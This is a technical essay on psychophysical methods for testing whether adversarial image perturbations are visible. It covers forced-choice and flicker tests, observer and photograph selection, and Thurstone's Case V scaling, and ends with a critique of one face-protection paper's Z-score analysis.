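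The ratings are better suited to comparing measures of image distance. The largest pixel change correlated with the average ratings at only 0.52, the lowest of any measure tested. Structural similarity reached 0.94, although it did very badly in Sen and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible. Fezza and colleagues used standard attacks at strengths from invisible to very annoying, and many measures can rank images across such a wide range. Sen and colleagues compared very different patterns, each at the strength where people just noticed it.

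Lyu and colleagues kept some of this control with a simpler arrangement. They recruited 72 people through Telegram and tested them in a single room on a 27-inch iMac. Each face appeared alone for two seconds, and participants then had ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 (certain that there are none) to 5 (strong artefacts everywhere). Everyone rated 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. The new attack, AIR, changes the lighting and adds noise with a budget of about 5/255, while the other two use about 13/255.

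Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 34.5% of the AIR images, to 61.1% and 74.1% of the images from the other attacks, and to 7.4% of the originals. Lyu and colleagues conclude that AIR has minimal impact on image quality, which seems generous, since AIR images received these scores more than four times as often as originals. The study includes originals, so the formula for the labelling task applies. Treating a 4 or 5 as the answer "perturbed" gives a d′ of about 1.05 for AIR, and 1.7 and 2.1 for the others. These figures are rough because they pool all participants, and because a 2 or 3 also meant that the person saw artefacts.

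In an online study, people use their own screens, and the researchers know little about the lighting or the viewing distance. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, let even their laboratory observers choose their own distance, because people view images from many distances in real life and the results should reflect that. This is a good argument for allowing such variation when the claim is about ordinary viewing. But the variation favours the attack when the claim is that nobody can see the change, because people with small, dim or distant screens are less likely to see it and so lower the average.

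### The standard for visually lossless compression

Image compression has a stricter model in the JPEG committee's *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (ISO/IEC, 2015), usually called 29170-2. It is meant for devices that lightly compress a picture on its way to the screen, where viewers should not notice the compression. It offers two forced-choice tests, one without flicker and one with it. In the flicker test, the observer sees two versions of a picture side by side, one steady and the other alternating between the original and the compressed image, and has to pick the one that flickers.

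The standard also covers eyesight tests, instructions, practice, lighting and reporting. Under ISO/IEC (2020), an amendment with the same title, observers normally sit at a distance where an ordinary image has 30 pixels per degree of visual angle, and they see each pair for no more than four seconds. Practice trials repeat any image observers get wrong until they get it right.

Sudhama, Cutone and colleagues (2018), in *Visually Lossless Compression of High Dynamic Range Images*, used the flicker test, alternating the images at 5 Hz. They recruited 176 people and excluded ten after the eyesight tests and another six for failing catch trials. Under the standard's recommended criterion, compression is visually lossless for an image if no observer answers correctly on more than 75% of trials.

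Sudhama and colleagues call this criterion extremely sensitive to outliers. Suppose ten observers do 30 trials on each of 20 images and can't see any difference. An observer who is guessing scores above 75% on a given image about once in 380 attempts. With 200 attempts, the chance that at least one image fails by luck is about 40%. Sudhama and colleagues therefore used a version based on the average and spread of the scores.

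The criterion is also lenient, because an image would pass even if every observer scored 70% on many trials, which would show that they could tell the two versions apart some of the time. "Visually lossless" in this sense is therefore weaker than "indistinguishable", despite the demanding display. The bird photographs at 8/255 in Redgrave and Czajka's survey would still almost certainly fail, since people flagged more than 80% of them without seeing the original alongside.

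*Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality* (Allison, Brunnström et al., 2018) suggests replacing the single label "visually lossless" with several levels, each tied to the test used to establish it. The same approach would suit "imperceptible" in papers on adversarial attacks.

### Practice, feedback and attention

Labelled practice examples show people what to look for. Jenadeleh and colleagues used compressed photographs to test whether people also need to be told after every trial if they were right. Each of 200 online workers judged 100 pairs by picking the side with the original. They judged the pairs twice, once with feedback (a message and a beep) and once without, in random order.

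Accuracy was 68.8% with feedback and 68.9% without, and it didn't improve over the session in either condition. Feedback made people slightly faster, and 97% preferred to have it. However, all the workers got feedback on six practice pairs before each condition, and those who began with feedback could use what they had learned in the second half. The experiment therefore shows that continuous feedback adds little after this kind of practice, but not that people can do without any feedback, especially with noise that looks less familiar than a badly compressed photograph.

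Online studies also need to detect people who aren't looking. Random clicking pulls accuracy towards 50%, which makes an attack seem less visible than it is. If attentive people score 80% and a quarter of the sample clicks at random, the average falls to 72.5%. Jenadeleh and colleagues mixed in 40 trap questions with strong, obvious distortion and dropped anyone who missed more than eight. A random clicker would pass this check about once in 11,000 attempts. The check and a limit on skipped questions removed 51 of the 200 workers.

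Trap questions have the advantage of being separate from the trials under study. Lin and colleagues instead ranked the remaining workers by their accuracy on the comparisons themselves and removed the least accurate until 80% of the answers were left. Some of the removed workers may have been attentive but unable to see the difference, so this filter raises the average accuracy. In a study of invisibility, removing unusually good scores as outliers would be worse, because it would discard the people who could see the perturbation.

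### Naive observers and trained inspectors

*Naive* observers don't know the purpose of the study and have no practice in judging images. Their scores help predict whether ordinary viewers would notice a perturbation. Trained inspectors know where noise tends to show and how to search for it, so their scores better indicate whether anyone can find it. Sudhama and colleagues had expert viewers help choose the test images, which naive observers then judged.

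An average score across naive observers can't support the claim that a perturbation is indistinguishable. If one person in ten always picks the right image and the other nine guess, the average is only 55%. Individual scores would reveal that person, which is also why the standard has a rule about the best observer. The right group of observers also depends on whom the attacker must deceive, since naive observers resemble people scrolling past a photograph but not forensic examiners.

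### Which photographs

Lyu and colleagues designed their attack to add less texture to smooth areas, where noise is most visible. This matters for portraits because they contain a lot of smooth skin. Their study used only faces, which suits a tool for protecting people's photographs, but the results may not carry over to pictures of foliage or gravel. A small change in pixel values can also look larger in a dark region.

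Mikhailiuk and colleagues asked observers to click where they saw a distortion, and the click locations explained some of the differences between photographs. In one photograph, most observers found the artefacts in a large, smooth area of sky, and their thresholds were close together. In another, some observers clicked on the sky and others on trees, grass or people, and thresholds varied unusually widely under one of the viewing conditions. An observer may miss a visible flaw in such a picture by looking in the wrong place.

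Sudhama and colleagues chose photographs that were difficult for the compression. They started with about 10,000 candidates, discarded those whose artefacts were too obvious or absent, and ended with 20. They then cropped each one to direct observers' attention to the relevant region. A random sample would instead show how visible the artefacts are in a typical photograph. Studies of attacks also have to decide how to select photographs. An attacker who can pick any photograph needs only one that hides the noise well, while a tool that must protect every portrait has to work on the least favourable ones. Twelve photographs, as in Fezza and colleagues' study, can cover a range of colours and textures but are too few to show how often difficult cases occur.

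### Noticing a perturbation and being influenced by it

Noise can affect people's answers whether or not they notice it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect on answers and deliberately used a perturbation budget of 32/255, large enough for people to notice on the screen.

Each of 38 participants sat 61 cm from the screen and saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing of it. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes even on clean photographs under these conditions, so a small influence on their choices can show up in the results.

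A drop in accuracy could simply mean that noise makes pictures harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but means it no longer lines up with the image. Accuracy was lower with the normal perturbation than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. Even with the pet photographs, only 22 of 35 participants did worse with the normal version.

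In another test, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an image of an aeroplane, altered at 40/255 to make models label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target reliably more than half the time in all three groups of images. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

The effect seems to depend on the short viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally don't change what people see when people can look for as long as they like. Their evidence is informal. It consists of printed examples for readers to inspect and an email survey of 13 participants about one image of a spider.

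In the later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, a budget of only 2/255 slightly swayed people's comparisons between two altered photographs, although people rarely misnamed objects even at much larger budgets. A naming task alone would have missed this influence, as well as any noise that participants saw and ignored.

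## Thurstone's Case V: from choices to a scale

A study that compares images at several noise budgets produces a percentage for each pair. Observers might call the 8/255 version noisier than the original on 70% of trials, and the 16/255 version noisier than the 8/255 version on 80%. Thurstone's model converts these percentages, which can't meaningfully be added, into distances that can, so researchers can place all the images on one scale.

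### From sensations to choices

People who compare the same two things several times don't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone concluded from this that a stimulus makes a slightly different impression each time, even on the same person. He called this impression a "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. Later writers usually call it a sensation. The researcher has to specify which quality observers compare, such as the heaviness of weights, the excellence of handwriting or, for perturbed images, noisiness.

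In the model, the sensations from image i follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢ and mean Sᵢ, the image's *scale value*. An observer who compares images i and j has one sensation from each and picks the image with the stronger one. This is usually the noisier image, but sometimes that image happens to look cleaner than usual and the observer picks the other. Without these reversals, the choices would give the order of the images but not the distances between them.

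The difference between the two sensations also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is Sᵢ − Sⱼ and its variance is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ, where r is the correlation between the two sensations on the same trial. If whatever makes one image look noisier also makes the other look noisier, r is positive, and the shared fluctuation cancels out of the difference. The observer picks i when the difference is above zero, so

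probability of picking i = Φ((Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ))

Let zᵢⱼ be the Z-score of this probability. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by the square root gives Thurstone's general law:

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = zᵢⱼ√(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ)

The general law has too many unknowns for most studies. Even with a single r for all pairs, three images have five unknowns and provide only three percentages. Thurstone calculated that a study would need at least five stimuli, which provide ten percentages for nine unknowns. He therefore set out five "cases", most of which simplify the law. Cases I and II use it in full, for one observer and for a group. Case III sets r to zero, Case IV adds that the standard deviations differ only a little, and Case V makes them all equal. With a common σ and no correlation, the square root becomes √(2σ²), and the law shrinks to

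Sᵢ − Sⱼ = zᵢⱼσ√2

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. However, *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) calls Case V the simplest and most popular version.

### The same model as d′

Sensations have no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. If σ is the unit, the distance between two images is √2 times the Z-score. This distance is d′, so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which rearranges to the 2AFC formula, accuracy = Φ(d′/√2). Case V is therefore the same model as the 2AFC formula, though it usually covers more than two images.

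Tsukida and Gupta use a different unit, setting each variance to ½ so that the difference between two sensations has a standard deviation of 1 and the distance equals the Z-score. An accuracy of 76% then gives a distance of 0.71, rather than 1 under the other convention. Both conventions are correct, but readers need to know which unit each paper uses before comparing their distances.

### Three images on one scale

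In a hypothetical study, observers compare a clean photograph and two perturbed versions of it, with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They see the images in pairs and say which is noisier. They choose 8/255 over clean on 70% of trials, 16/255 over 8/255 on 80%, and 16/255 over clean on 90%. These proportions correspond to z-scores of 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28.

The table shows how strongly observers chose the image in each row over the image in each column. Swapping the two images reverses the sign, and an image's distance from itself is zero. The average of each row is that image's scale value, in units where distance equals the Z-score.

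| | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −0.52 | −1.28 | −0.60 |
| 8/255 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.84 | −0.11 |
| 16/255 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.71 |

Zero on this scale is the average of the three images' values, so a value of zero does not mean that a perturbation is invisible. Adding 0.60 to every value puts the clean image at 0, 8/255 at 0.50 and 16/255 at 1.31, without changing the distances between them. The distance from 8/255 to 16/255 is larger than the distance from clean to 8/255, although the perturbation budget rises by 8/255 both times.

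Averaging is necessary because the three Z-scores don't quite agree. The two smaller steps add up to 1.37, but the direct comparison of 16/255 with clean gives 1.28. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that the row averages are the least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared disagreements. Here they spread the discrepancy evenly over the three pairs.

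To see how well the scale fits, the researcher can turn its distances back into percentages.

| Pair | Observed | Distance on the scale | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 over clean | 70% | 0.50 | 69.0% |
| 16/255 over 8/255 | 80% | 0.81 | 79.2% |
| 16/255 over clean | 90% | 1.31 | 90.5% |

The predictions are within one percentage point of the observations, so the distances of the two perturbed images from the clean one summarize the three percentages with little loss. The reduction is greater with more images, since ten images have 45 pairs but only nine such distances.

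### Just noticeable differences

Many image-quality studies express distances in just noticeable differences (JNDs), where 1 JND is the distance at which observers choose correctly 75% of the time. The Z-score of 75% is 0.67, so dividing a distance in Z-scores by 0.67 gives JNDs. In the invented study, the 8/255 image is 0.74 JNDs from the clean one (d′ = 0.70), and the 16/255 image is 1.94 JNDs from it (d′ = 1.85).

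*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains why 75% is the usual figure. If half the observers detect the difference, and the other half guess and are right half the time, 75% will be correct. This explanation comes from a threshold model, in which people either detect a difference or don't. In Thurstone's model nobody guesses, because every image produces a sensation and one is always stronger. A result of 75% correct fits both models, but they describe the observers' experience differently.

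The exact figure is a convention. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, sets its threshold at a d′ of 1, which corresponds to 76% correct, or about 1.05 JNDs.

A difference below 1 JND can still be visible, although the name suggests otherwise. At half a JND, observers should still choose correctly 63% of the time, and at a fifth of a JND, 55%. A report that a perturbation is "below 1 JND" shows only that accuracy was below 75%.

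### Fitting the scale

Simple averaging gives every Z-score the same weight, but some are much less reliable than others. With 100 trials per pair, the standard error of the Z-score is about 0.13 when the proportion is 55% and 0.37 when it is 99%. Near 100%, one or two answers can change the Z-score a lot. Thurstone proposed weights to correct for this, and *maximum likelihood* now corrects for it better.

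Maximum likelihood finds the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of times observers chose i over j. In Z-score units, the method looks for the scale values that maximise

the sum over all pairs of cᵢⱼ ln Φ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) + cⱼᵢ ln Φ(Sⱼ − Sᵢ)

Maximum likelihood has no formula for the distances when a study has three or more images, so a computer searches for them. With 100 trials per pair, the invented study gives distances from the clean image of 0.50 for 8/255 and 1.32 for 16/255, almost the same as those from averaging. The methods differ more when some pairs have few trials or very lopsided results. Maximum likelihood can also handle studies that test only some pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the images.

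The likelihood can also be used to calculate confidence intervals for the distances. If all the answers are independent, the approximate 95% intervals in the invented study are 0.28 to 0.72 for 8/255 and 1.07 to 1.57 for 16/255. The first interval corresponds to an accuracy between 61% and 76%.

Answers from the same person are rarely independent, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend computing confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. The researcher draws participants at random from the study, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then fits the scale to that sample. The researcher repeats both steps, usually more than 500 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. In their simulations, both the intervals and the errors could be very large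 with fewer than 20 participants.

Error bars on separate scale values don't reliably show whether two images differ, because the errors in those values can be positively correlated. In one example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, two conditions have variances of 0.431 and 0.683, and a covariance of 0.486. The variance of the difference is 0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 1.114. The researcher should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself.

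*Empirical formula for creating error bars for the method of paired comparison* uses simulated Case V experiments to derive a quicker alternative, a formula that predicts the error from the numbers of stimuli and observations.

### When everyone agrees

If all 30 observers choose the 16/255 image over the clean one, the proportion is 1 and its Z-score is infinite. The real distance between the images is finite, but the study has too few trials for any observer to have chosen the clean image.

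Tsukida and Gupta describe a standard fix that moves half a vote to the losing side, so that 30 out of 30 becomes 29.5 out of 30, with a Z-score of 2.13. But when the vote is unanimous, the corrected score reflects the number of observers more than the image. Ten unanimous observers would give 1.64, and 300 would give 2.94.

Researchers have also tried leaving out extreme results. Mosteller reports that they usually dropped Z-scores beyond about 2. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that dropping unanimous pairs makes the distances too small, because it discards the clearest differences.

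Maximum likelihood can use unanimous answers as they are because it doesn't require a Z-score for each pair. If everyone chooses 16/255 over clean but people disagree on the other two pairs, the answers to those pairs keep the estimate finite. If everyone chooses the 16/255 image in every comparison, the estimate has no finite value, because moving that image further from the others always improves the fit. The same happens in a study with only two images when the answers are unanimous. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that even when the estimates are finite, unanimous answers make them too far apart on average. They reduce this bias by adding a *prior*, an assumption that very large distances are unlikely.

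It is better to avoid unanimous pairs. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk find scaling especially unreliable when images are more than 2 units apart on their scale, where 2 units corresponds to 91% correct answers. To place a very noisy image, researchers can include intermediate budgets and compare images at neighbouring budgets.

### Checking the fit

In the third part of his *Remarks*, Mosteller developed a test of whether Case V fits the data. The test compares each observed proportion with the one the fitted scale predicts. It first converts every proportion p into an angle, θ = arcsin √p, because the sampling error of the angle is about the same whatever the proportion. With angles in degrees and n trials per pair, the test statistic is

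χ² = n × (sum of squared differences between observed and fitted angles) / 821

A large χ² means the model fits badly. The cutoff depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of percentages left over after fitting the scale, which is (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 for k images. With three images there is one degree of freedom, and the model fails the test at the usual 5% level if χ² is above 3.84. With two images there are none, so Case V fits any single accuracy figure perfectly, and the figure isn't evidence for the model.

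With 100 trials per pair, the invented study has a χ² of 0.11. The same small misfit would reach 3.84 at about 3,400 trials per pair.

Passing the test is weak evidence for Case V when a study is small. Mosteller gave an example with three stimuli close together and 48 observations per pair. Even if one proportion was 12.5 percentage points away from the value consistent with the others, the test would reject Case V only 16% of the time, compared with 5% when the model is correct.

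Some software instead reports a goodness-of-fit index, which can be misleading. In the manual for the R package *psych*, Revelle shows that the package's index is practically perfect even for random data. The index compares the squared errors with the squared proportions. If every proportion is about 50% and the predictions are off by five percentage points, the index is 0.99. Studies of faint perturbations produce many proportions near 50%, so their index would be high even if the model fit poorly.

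### Are clean and perturbed images equally variable?

Case V assumes that the apparent noisiness of a perturbed image varies as much as that of a clean one. This is doubtful. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in yes-or-no detection tasks, sensations often vary more when a target is present than when it is absent. The same could easily happen with adversarial noise. An observer who looks at a patch of sky may see the noise clearly, while one who looks at the grass next to it sees none. A clean image has no adversarial noise, so its apparent noisiness may vary less.

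In another paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed how much unequal variability can matter. In his example, specimen B's standard deviation is one and a half times A's, and C's is one and a half times B's. B lies above A by one of A's standard deviations, and C lies above B by one of B's. Observers would choose B over A 71% of the time, and C over B just as often. Case V would therefore make the two steps equal, although the second is 50% larger.

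Mosteller's test would probably miss this. If the two steps were equal, observers should choose C over A about 86.6% of the time, and under Thurstone's assumptions they would do so 84.5% of the time. A study would need about 2,500 trials per pair to have an even chance of detecting the misfit.

In the second part of the *Remarks*, Mosteller showed that when a single stimulus has an unusual standard deviation, Case V puts that stimulus in the wrong place but spaces all the others correctly. If the clean image is that stimulus, the scale still gives the correct distances between perturbation budgets, but it gets their distances from the clean image wrong, and those are the distances that matter for visibility.

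A study with more noise levels can use a model that lets the standard deviations differ. Mosteller calculated that testing such a model requires at least five stimuli, because fitting it to fewer leaves no percentages to test it with. A clean image and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 would be just enough. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes how to estimate the standard deviations and gives a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

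### Are the two sensations uncorrelated?

Thurstone described two opposing effects on the correlation. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. But a very fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes the correlation negative. He thought the correlation would be close to zero for complex material such as handwriting, especially when the specimens differ only slightly.

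An observer's impressions of a photograph and its perturbed copy are probably positively correlated, because the images are nearly identical. A wall's grain shows in both, and glare on the screen hides detail in both. Observers can also compare matching patches, so fluctuations caused by the photograph itself largely cancel out.

In the first part of the *Remarks*, Mosteller showed that Case V doesn't need the correlation to be zero, as long as it is the same for every pair. With a common correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r) for all pairs. This changes every distance by the same factor, so the relative spacing stays the same.

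The correlation affects the conversion to d′. If observers choose correctly 70% of the time, Case V gives a d′ of 0.74. With a correlation of 0.8, the average sensations would be only 0.33 standard deviations apart, and observers would reach 70% only because comparing the images directly removes most of the fluctuation. The same observers would do much worse if they had to label the images one at a time. Case V scales from side-by-side comparisons therefore don't reliably predict whether people would notice a perturbation without seeing the original.

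Correlations are also unlikely to be equal if some pairs in a study show two versions of one photograph and others show two different photographs. Versions of the same photograph have more in common, so the same difference in noisiness would produce a higher percentage and look like a larger distance. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a separate scale to each photograph.

### Is visibility a single dimension?

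A single scale makes sense if images differ only in how noisy they look. This is plausible when one attack is applied to one photograph at several strengths, but less plausible when comparing attacks, where one adds fine grain, another shifts the colours and a third bends the edges of objects.

Suppose observers choose the grainy image over the colour-shifted one 60% of the time, the colour-shifted image over the bent one 60% of the time, and the bent image over the grainy one 60% of the time. Each image wins one comparison and loses the other, so its Z-scores cancel. Case V gives all three a scale value of zero and predicts 50% for every pair, although observers have a consistent preference in each. Mosteller's test detects this kind of failure well. With 100 trials per pair, χ² would be about 12, far above the limit of 3.84.

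Two images can also have the same scale value and still look different. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the example of a blurred photograph and a noisy one, which observers may find equally degraded but can still tell apart. They therefore prefer to call the unit a *just objectionable difference* when observers judge quality, and to keep the term JND for whether people can see a difference.

For perturbed images, the scale depends on the question observers answer. If they choose the better of two images, the scale measures quality, and a plainly visible perturbation that slightly sharpens a photograph could score as well as the original. If they choose the noisier one, it measures noisiness and may miss a change in colour. To measure visibility, a study needs to ask about it, for example by asking which of two images differs more from a marked original.

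### Can researchers pool the answers?

Thurstone's law originally described one person making the same comparison many times. Thurstone extended it to groups by assuming that people's impressions across the group also follow a normal distribution, which he considered safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". In a study of faint noise, the group may well be split, since some people have sharp eyesight and good screens and others don't.

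Suppose half the participants see no difference between the images and are right 50% of the time. The other half follow Case V perfectly, with Z-scores of 1 for clean against 8/255, 1 for 8/255 against 16/255, and 2 for clean against 16/255. Pooling everyone's answers gives 67%, 67% and 74%, but Case V would predict 81% for the third pair from the first two. The pooled data don't fit the model, even though each half does on its own, with all distances at zero for the half who are guessing. Detecting this misfit half the time would take about 330 trials per pair. Fitting a scale to each participant would reveal the split more directly.

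Most studies also collect many answers from each person. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that individual differences cause correlated errors in the percentages. Mosteller's test does not account for this correlation, so it tends to accept Case V when it should not.

Pooling over different conditions can have a similar effect. Mosteller tried his test on the 1948 results of baseball's American League, treating the eight teams as stimuli and their games as comparisons. Case V fitted well, and in other baseball data it usually fitted too well. One suggested reason was that teams play both at home and away. A team that wins 75% of its games in one place and 25% in the other wins half overall, but its total varies less than the number of heads in the same number of coin tosses, because the schedule fixes how many games are easy.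 A study that shows fixed numbers of easy and hard photographs reduces variation in much the same way, so its results may pass the test for that reason even if Case V is wrong.

The normality assumption is the least troublesome. Mosteller called it more of a computational device than anything else. A common alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, replaces the normal curve with the very similar logistic curve. From the two smaller steps in the invented study, Bradley–Terry predicts that 16/255 would be chosen over clean 90.3% of the time, and Case V predicts 91.4%. The observed value is 90%, and an ordinary study couldn't show which model was right.

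### Case V in image-quality research

Research on image quality still uses Case V widely, often with far more images than Thurstone could have handled. Men, Hosu and colleagues (2020) ranked 155 methods for creating in-between video frames in *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification*. Comparing every pair of results in each of eight scenes would have taken 95,480 pairs. They instead compared each image with six others chosen at random, for a total of 3,720 pairs with 20 votes each, and then fitted a scale to each scene.

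They also exaggerated the flaws and enlarged the worst regions to help the 293 online workers see them. They argue that this should preserve the order of the methods, which was what they needed. It doesn't preserve the distances between methods, so a JND on the resulting scale applies to the exaggerated images. The same would be true of a study that amplified adversarial noise before showing it to observers.

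Men, Lin and colleagues used amplification, zoom and flicker to build a dataset with much finer steps, based on more than 1.7 million answers. One part has ten photographs with seven types of distortion, each at 12 levels spread evenly over 3 JNDs. Neighbouring levels are a quarter of a JND apart, so we would expect an observer to choose correctly only 57% of the time without amplification, zoom or flicker. Weak perturbations typically produce differences this small, and measuring them requires either very many answers or a more sensitive display.

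Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, used Case V for a JPEG standard on light fields, which record a scene from many viewpoints at once. Fifty observers rated 144 processed versions of eight scenes against the originals, on a four-point scale from "same" to "much worse". Each observer then directly compared only pairs of versions they had rated equally. The researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and half-votes for ties, and replaced ties with the results of direct comparisons where available. They then fitted Case V by maximum likelihood, with the original set at zero.

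This procedure fits poorly with the assumption of independent answers, because a single rating decides the outcome of comparisons with many other versions of the scene. Mahmoudpour and colleagues checked the result by using the scale to predict 3,545 direct comparisons from one of their two laboratories. They scored the predictions by average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the scale gave to the observer's actual choice, where values closer to zero are better. The laboratory's own scale scored −1.018, the other laboratory's −1.058, and a scale based only on ratings −1.119.

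The small gap between the laboratories suggests that the scale is reproducible, and the direct comparisons clearly improved it. But all three scored worse than −0.693, the score for giving every pair a probability of 50%. Their predictions must have been too extreme, since a 95% prediction that turns out wrong scores −3.0, and a few of these pull down the average. The choice of pairs may explain this. The scale reflects how the whole group saw two versions, but the test used only pairs that the observer had just rated as equal, so the differences were probably smaller for that observer than the scale implied.

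## A three-choice study reported in Z-scores

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, Xide Xu and three colleagues use Case V to report how well people could tell perturbed photographs from their originals. With a handful of photographs of someone, anybody can tune an image generator to produce new, realistic pictures of that person. Xu and colleagues perturb the photographs beforehand so that a generator tuned on them produces distorted pictures. The perturbation needs to be hard to notice because people want the protected photographs they post to look normal.

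A larger budget protects better but is easier to see. Xu and colleagues measured protection with an automated score that rises as the generator's pictures get worse. For one of their two attacks, the score rose from 21 without protection to 29 at 4/255, 38 at 8/255 and 46 at 16/255. They ran their main experiments at 4/255 and call the noise at that budget imperceptible. Looking at their own images, they found any change hard to see at 4/255 and more pronounced above 8/255, and they ran the user study to test this impression.

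### Design and results

For each budget, Xu and colleagues chose ten people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, and paired three high-resolution photographs of each person with their perturbed versions. Twenty-six volunteers judged the resulting 30 pairs, giving 780 judgements per budget. They saw each pair side by side and answered the question "Which image is perturbed?" with the first, the second or "both images are the same".

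The photographs in a pair always differed, so "same" was never correct. The error rate therefore includes both volunteers who mistakenly picked the original and those who reported no difference, and Xu and colleagues don't give separate counts. They also don't describe the screen, the viewing distance, the time allowed or any practice, or say which of their attacks produced the images.

The first four columns of the table show their results. The last two follow from the error rate.

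| Noise budget | Mean Z-score | Standard deviation | Error rate | Accuracy | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −0.39 | 0.25 | 0.650 | 35.0% | −0.39 |
| 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.392 | 60.8% | 0.27 |
| 16/255 | 1.23 | 0.29 | 0.117 | 88.3% | 1.19 |

Out of 30 pairs, the average volunteer got 10 or 11 right at 4/255, about 18 at 8/255 and 26 or 27 at 16/255.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the noise at 16/255 was clearly perceptible, citing the high Z-score, the very low error rate, and the low standard deviation, which they take as a sign that volunteers agreed. At 8/255, they interpret a Z-score near zero as discrimination at threshold level, a mix of partial detection and low perception, and cite the moderate error rate and higher standard deviation as support.

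They take the negative Z-score at 4/255 as confirmation that the images were perceptually indistinguishable. They describe the 35% accuracy as "statistically identical to random chance" for a three-choice task, and the low standard deviation as a consensus that there was no difference to spot. They conclude that perturbations at this budget are visually indistinguishable in practice.

Volunteers saw the noise at 16/255 and did much worse at 4/255. But the Z-scores add less to the argument than Xu and colleagues suggest.

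### Where the Z-scores probably come from

Xu and colleagues attribute the Z-scores to Case V but don't explain how they calculated them. The scores appear to be accuracies transformed by Φ⁻¹, which gives the reported −0.39 and comes within 0.01 and 0.04 of the other two values. Other common units fit worse. The three values would be −0.54, 0.39 and 1.68 as d′, and −0.57, 0.41 and 1.76 in JNDs.

The match also makes it almost certain that Xu and colleagues counted "same" answers as failures in the Z-scores, as they did in the error rate. If they had left these answers out, or split each one into half a vote for each image, the Z-score at 4/255 would have been higher than −0.39, unless hardly anyone had answered "same".

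The small gaps in the other two rows probably come from averaging. Xu and colleagues describe the standard deviation as a measure of agreement among participants, so they presumably averaged Z-scores calculated separately for each volunteer. This gives a different result from pooling all the answers first, because the same change in accuracy moves the Z-score more near 0% and 100%. If two volunteers score 80% and 96%, their Z-scores are 0.84 and 1.75, which average 1.30, but their pooled accuracy of 88% has a Z-score of only 1.17. The effect reverses below 50% and nearly disappears close to 50%.

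The reported figures can be used to check this explanation. If the volunteers' Z-scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then

pooled accuracy = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

With the reported means and standard deviations, the formula gives accuracies of 35.3%, 60.5% and 88.1%. The actual accuracies were 35.0%, 60.8% and 88.3%, so individual averaging explains the table well.

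Xu and colleagues mention no correction for perfect scores, although a single one would give an infinite Z-score and make the average infinite too. Either nobody had a perfect score or they adjusted it in a way they don't describe. If every volunteer had an 88.3% chance of being right on each pair at 16/255, the probability that at least one of the 26 had a perfect score would be 47%. It would be higher if some volunteers were better than others.

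### A distance with the wrong sign

*ColorPeel* (2024), a paper on making image generators produce exact colours, applies Case V in a more ordinary way in its user study. Fifteen observers saw the desired colour in the centre of the screen, with a picture made by the new method on one side and one made by one of four rival methods on the other. They had to choose one of the two pictures. A Z-score of zero here means observers chose the two methods equally often.

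In the face study, the corresponding scale would run from images that look clean to images that look perturbed, and the Z-score would be the distance from the original to its perturbed version. The distance would be zero if people couldn't tell the two apart. It would be negative if the original usually looked more perturbed than the altered copy, so the score of −0.39 at 4/255 doesn't confirm that the images were indistinguishable. Read literally, the scores would even mean that the perturbed images differed more from the originals at 4/255 than at 8/255, where the score was 0.28, because −0.39 is further from zero.

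That is very unlikely to be what the volunteers saw. A much simpler explanation is that many of them answered "same" and counting these answers as failures pushed the accuracy below 50%. Thurstone said that his law applies when observers can't give "equal" judgements. He suspected that observers don't always follow the stronger sensation when the difference is very small, but he ignored the effect. Offering a "same" option makes the effect too large to ignore, because it encourages observers to disregard small differences.

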